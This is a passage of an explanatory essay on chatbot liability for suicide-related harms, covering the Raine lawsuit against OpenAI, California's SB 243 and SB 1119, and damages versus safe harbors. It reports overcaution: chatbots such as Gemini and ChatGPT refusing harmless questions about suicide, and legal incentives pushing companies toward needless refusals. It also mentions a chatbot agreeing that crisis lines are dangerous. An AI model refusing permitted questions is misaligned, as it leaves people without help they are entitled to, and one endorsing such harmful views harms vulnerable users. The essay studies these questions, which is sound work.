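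Stored scores don't necessarily show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam, because companies know things mainly through their employees and possibly no employee opened his scores. The families have a better argument that OpenAI could have known many users were discussing suicide, since its employees chose the categories and thresholds and presumably saw totals. That knowledge supports a claim that OpenAI should have warned the public. To show that it should have called Adam's parents, the Raines need evidence that it knew about Adam.

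A company could partly protect itself by not scanning for suicidal messages, because a family would then have no flags to show a jury, and punitive damages in particular would be harder to win. But this would not help much with the other claims, which also cover dangers the company should have discovered. The chat logs would still exist too, and the family's lawyers could run a classifier on them after the death.

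A company is more likely to respond in subtler ways, such as continuing to scan but deleting the scores quickly, setting high thresholds, or not studying the conversations that went wrong. Any of these would leave less evidence and make the product harder to fix. OpenAI has not obviously done this. In October 2025, while the Raines were suing it, the company published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and any family whose relative died after that can now quote the figure.

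The wording of a law can improve or worsen companies' incentives. An earlier version of California's companion chatbot bill, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject first. Better detection would have made a company's numbers look worse. Legislators replaced both counts with the number of crisis referrals, which avoids that problem but rewards companies for showing a phone number as often as possible. The change also removed a useful figure, the number of times a chatbot brought up suicide first.

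### What California's companion chatbot law requires

The final version of California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT is probably covered, because people use it for much more than that, but OpenAI could argue that a general assistant is not a companion. The family suing over Gemini may get the first ruling on a similar question.

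Under SB 243, a company can't offer a companion chatbot to anyone, adult or child, unless it maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of it. From July 2027, companies must also report their referrals and protocols to the state each year, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.

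The law doesn't define "suicide content." The phrase could mean only text that encourages suicide or explains how to do it, or it could also include a novelist's scene or a list of things to lock away from someone at risk. A cautious company has some reason to adopt the broader reading. The law requires a company to maintain a protocol, not to achieve a result, so a company whose protocol fails once can argue that it obeyed the law.

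Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't say whether each bad reply is a separate violation. If it is, and a user received 50 of them, the minimum would be:

50 × $1,000 = $50,000

That amount is small compared with the damages for a death, but it could make suing worthwhile for someone who survived and would struggle to put a dollar figure on the harm. SB 243 has no penalty for refusing to answer a harmless question, so it adds to the imbalance in the invented example.

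In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). SB 1119 replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much longer ones and keeps the suicide protocol for all users. Most of the new duties begin in July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026).

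*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a company that "determines" a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm to either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. A company that makes fewer determinations therefore has fewer duties. Even after making one, a company could satisfy this part of the law without telling a parent.

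Adam's Law requires companies to turn off memory between conversations by default for most minors and to take reasonable steps to ensure that chatbots don't discourage children from confiding in adults. Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue for damages.

The new law does almost nothing for adults directly, but it may still affect them. A company that doesn't determine users' ages must treat everyone as a child, which includes a default limit of two hours a day. The protocol for children covers statements that "promote" suicide or self-harm, while the older provision for all users refers to suicide content in general. Read literally, the older provision restricts what a chatbot may tell an adult more than the children's protocol restricts what it may tell a child, which legislators are very unlikely to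 have intended.

### Damages, standards and safe harbors

The best argument for relying on damages is that companies know far more about their chatbots than legislators do, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Lawsuits can also address conduct that nobody thought to regulate, such as a chatbot agreeing that crisis lines are dangerous, and they let families demand internal records that a company would not publish voluntarily.

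Apart from the imbalance between answers and refusals, the main drawback of damages is that juries judge in hindsight. They study one conversation that came before a death, but not the thousands in which a similar answer did no harm or some good. When settlements are secret, like those over Character.AI, other companies can't learn from them which replies caused the trouble.

A statute could set standards for how often chatbots give dangerous detail and how often they refuse harmless questions. It could also make companies test their models in long conversations and publish both rates. But a standard that is too strict can keep the product off the market. In 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm, according to the Associated Press' *California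 Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026). No company could honestly guarantee that, so the bill would have worked much like a ban on chatbots for minors.

A safe harbor would protect a company from some or all damages if it met a set standard. Suppose this cut the chance of paying after an acceptable answer from 20 percent to 2 percent in the first case of the invented example. Answering would then cost $0.4 million and refusing $0.3 million, a difference of only 10 cents a question. The wish to keep customers could easily outweigh that difference, leaving the company freer to choose the reply it thought safest.

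The duties in both of California's chatbot laws add to those under other laws, so a company can comply fully and still lose a negligence suit. There are decent reasons not to protect companies from suits just because they comply. Clinicians often disagree about the right reply, so legislators who wrote a safe harbor now would be fixing a standard that nobody has shown to save lives. A company might also meet every written requirement while ignoring a danger that its own classifiers had detected.

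A compromise would treat a company's compliance with safety standards as evidence of care, which a family could rebut by showing that the company knew its safeguards were failing. That would preserve the families' strongest claims but give companies less certainty, and their lawyers might still advise them to have their chatbots refuse.

Whether the law should offer chatbot companies a safe harbor depends largely on how much harm needless refusals do. If they rarely hurt anyone, the imbalance in the law matters little and a safe harbor would mostly protect companies. If they often leave people in danger without help, damages alone will probably make chatbots worse for the people that the families who sue want to protect.

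### Have the suits changed what adults are told?

The most direct public evidence comes from Altman. On 14 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health and would now relax the restrictions "in most cases" (Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025)). After a backlash, he said the company had "no plan to change" its strict mental health policies, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025). OpenAI apparently would loosen its rules on sex and personality to please adults while keeping those for people in crisis.

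The restrictions fit the idea that liability makes companies cautious, but Altman didn't attribute them to lawsuits. OpenAI may have been worried about its users, its reputation or Congress. Altman also didn't say how often ChatGPT refused adults before and after the change.

Other evidence suggests the suits are only part of the explanation. McBain and colleagues found Gemini avoiding a harmless question about suicide rates in October 2024, the month of the first family suit, so some of the excessive caution probably predates the suits. OpenAI also banned its models from enabling self-harm well before the Raines sued. Three weeks after the Raines sued, Altman wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story depicting a suicide, a request that a company concerned only with avoiding damages would have refused.

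OpenAI reports improvements, but its count of undesired replies doesn't separate needless refusals from dangerous answers, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT now refuses more harmless questions. A better test would ask versions of ChatGPT from before and after August 2025 the same questions from adults. McBain's 30 questions would be a good start. If the newer versions refuse more of the harmless ones, the lawsuits would be a plausible cause. Researchers would also have to check whether chatbots from companies that no family had sued changed in the same way.
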